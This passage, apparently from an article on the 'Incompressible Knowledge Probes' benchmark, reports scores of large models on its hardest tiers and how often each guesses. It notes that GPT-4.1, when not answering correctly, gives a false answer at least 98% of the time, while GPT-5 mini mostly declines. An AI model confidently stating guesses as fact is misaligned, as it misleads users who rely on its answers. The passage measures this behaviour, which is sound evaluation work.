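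*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* is more useful for testing the largest current models, since they still miss most of its hardest questions. On the seventh tier, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 each scored 20%, and the highest score of any model was about 28%. Some of those correct answers may be lucky guesses, and Li considers nine of the tier's questions too easy to belong there.

In Li's results, models also differed greatly in how often they guessed. On the three hardest tiers, GPT-4.1 answered about half the questions correctly and GPT-5 mini about 12%. When GPT-4.1 didn't answer correctly, it gave a false answer at least 98% of the time, compared with 3% to 4% for GPT-5 mini. GPT-4.1, the more accurate model, therefore made false statements on nearly half of these questions, and GPT-5 mini on about 3%.
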